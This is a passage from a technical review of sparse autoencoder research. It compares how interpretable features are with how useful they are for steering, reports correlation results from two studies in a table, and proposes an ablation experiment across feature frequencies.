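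An interpretable feature also isn't necessarily a useful one. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders with about 16,000 features each and tested how well people could control the model by amplifying features. The rank agreement between interpretability and control was 0.30, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. It was 0.54 for autoencoders with an L0 of about 50, where features fire on about 0.3% of tokens on average, and −0.22 at an L0 of about 520, where the average is about 3.2%. With 15 autoencoders at each level, only the 0.54 is statistically clear. The study compared whole autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether rarer features within one autoencoder are more useful.

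Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested frequency more directly. For 300 features in each of four models, he added the feature's direction to the model's activations and measured two things. One was how consistently this changed the output across contexts, and the other was how many later features it disturbed. He then tried to predict both from statistics gathered beforehand. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and measured values for three of the models:

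| Model | Outcome | Frequency alone | Activation strength alone | Other statistics combined, without strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Consistency | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small | Features disturbed | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Pythia 70M | Consistency | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Pythia 70M | Features disturbed | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Consistency | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
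| Gemma 2 2B | Features disturbed | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

In the fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, the combined statistics outperformed frequency by an average of 0.45 across eight outcomes. The best single predictors were mostly geometric, such as how close a feature's direction is to its neighbours' and how strongly the feature affects the output.

Two of Duan's choices would weaken any real correlation with frequency, though. He left out features that almost never or almost always fired, and the rest had average frequencies between 0.9% and 1.7%, depending on the model. He also estimated each frequency from only the last token of 2,048 passages, so a feature at 1% fired about 20 times, which gives a relative error of about 22%.

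Steering also differs from removal in how frequency can affect the result. Duan added the same amount of each feature's direction whether or not the feature was active on that text, so how often it normally fires could not directly influence the result. Removal has an effect only where the feature is active, so its average effect must depend on frequency. To test directly whether the effect per firing also depends on frequency, an experiment could remove features one at a time across the whole range of frequencies, including the rare features that most protocols skip, and report the effect per firing within each frequency band.
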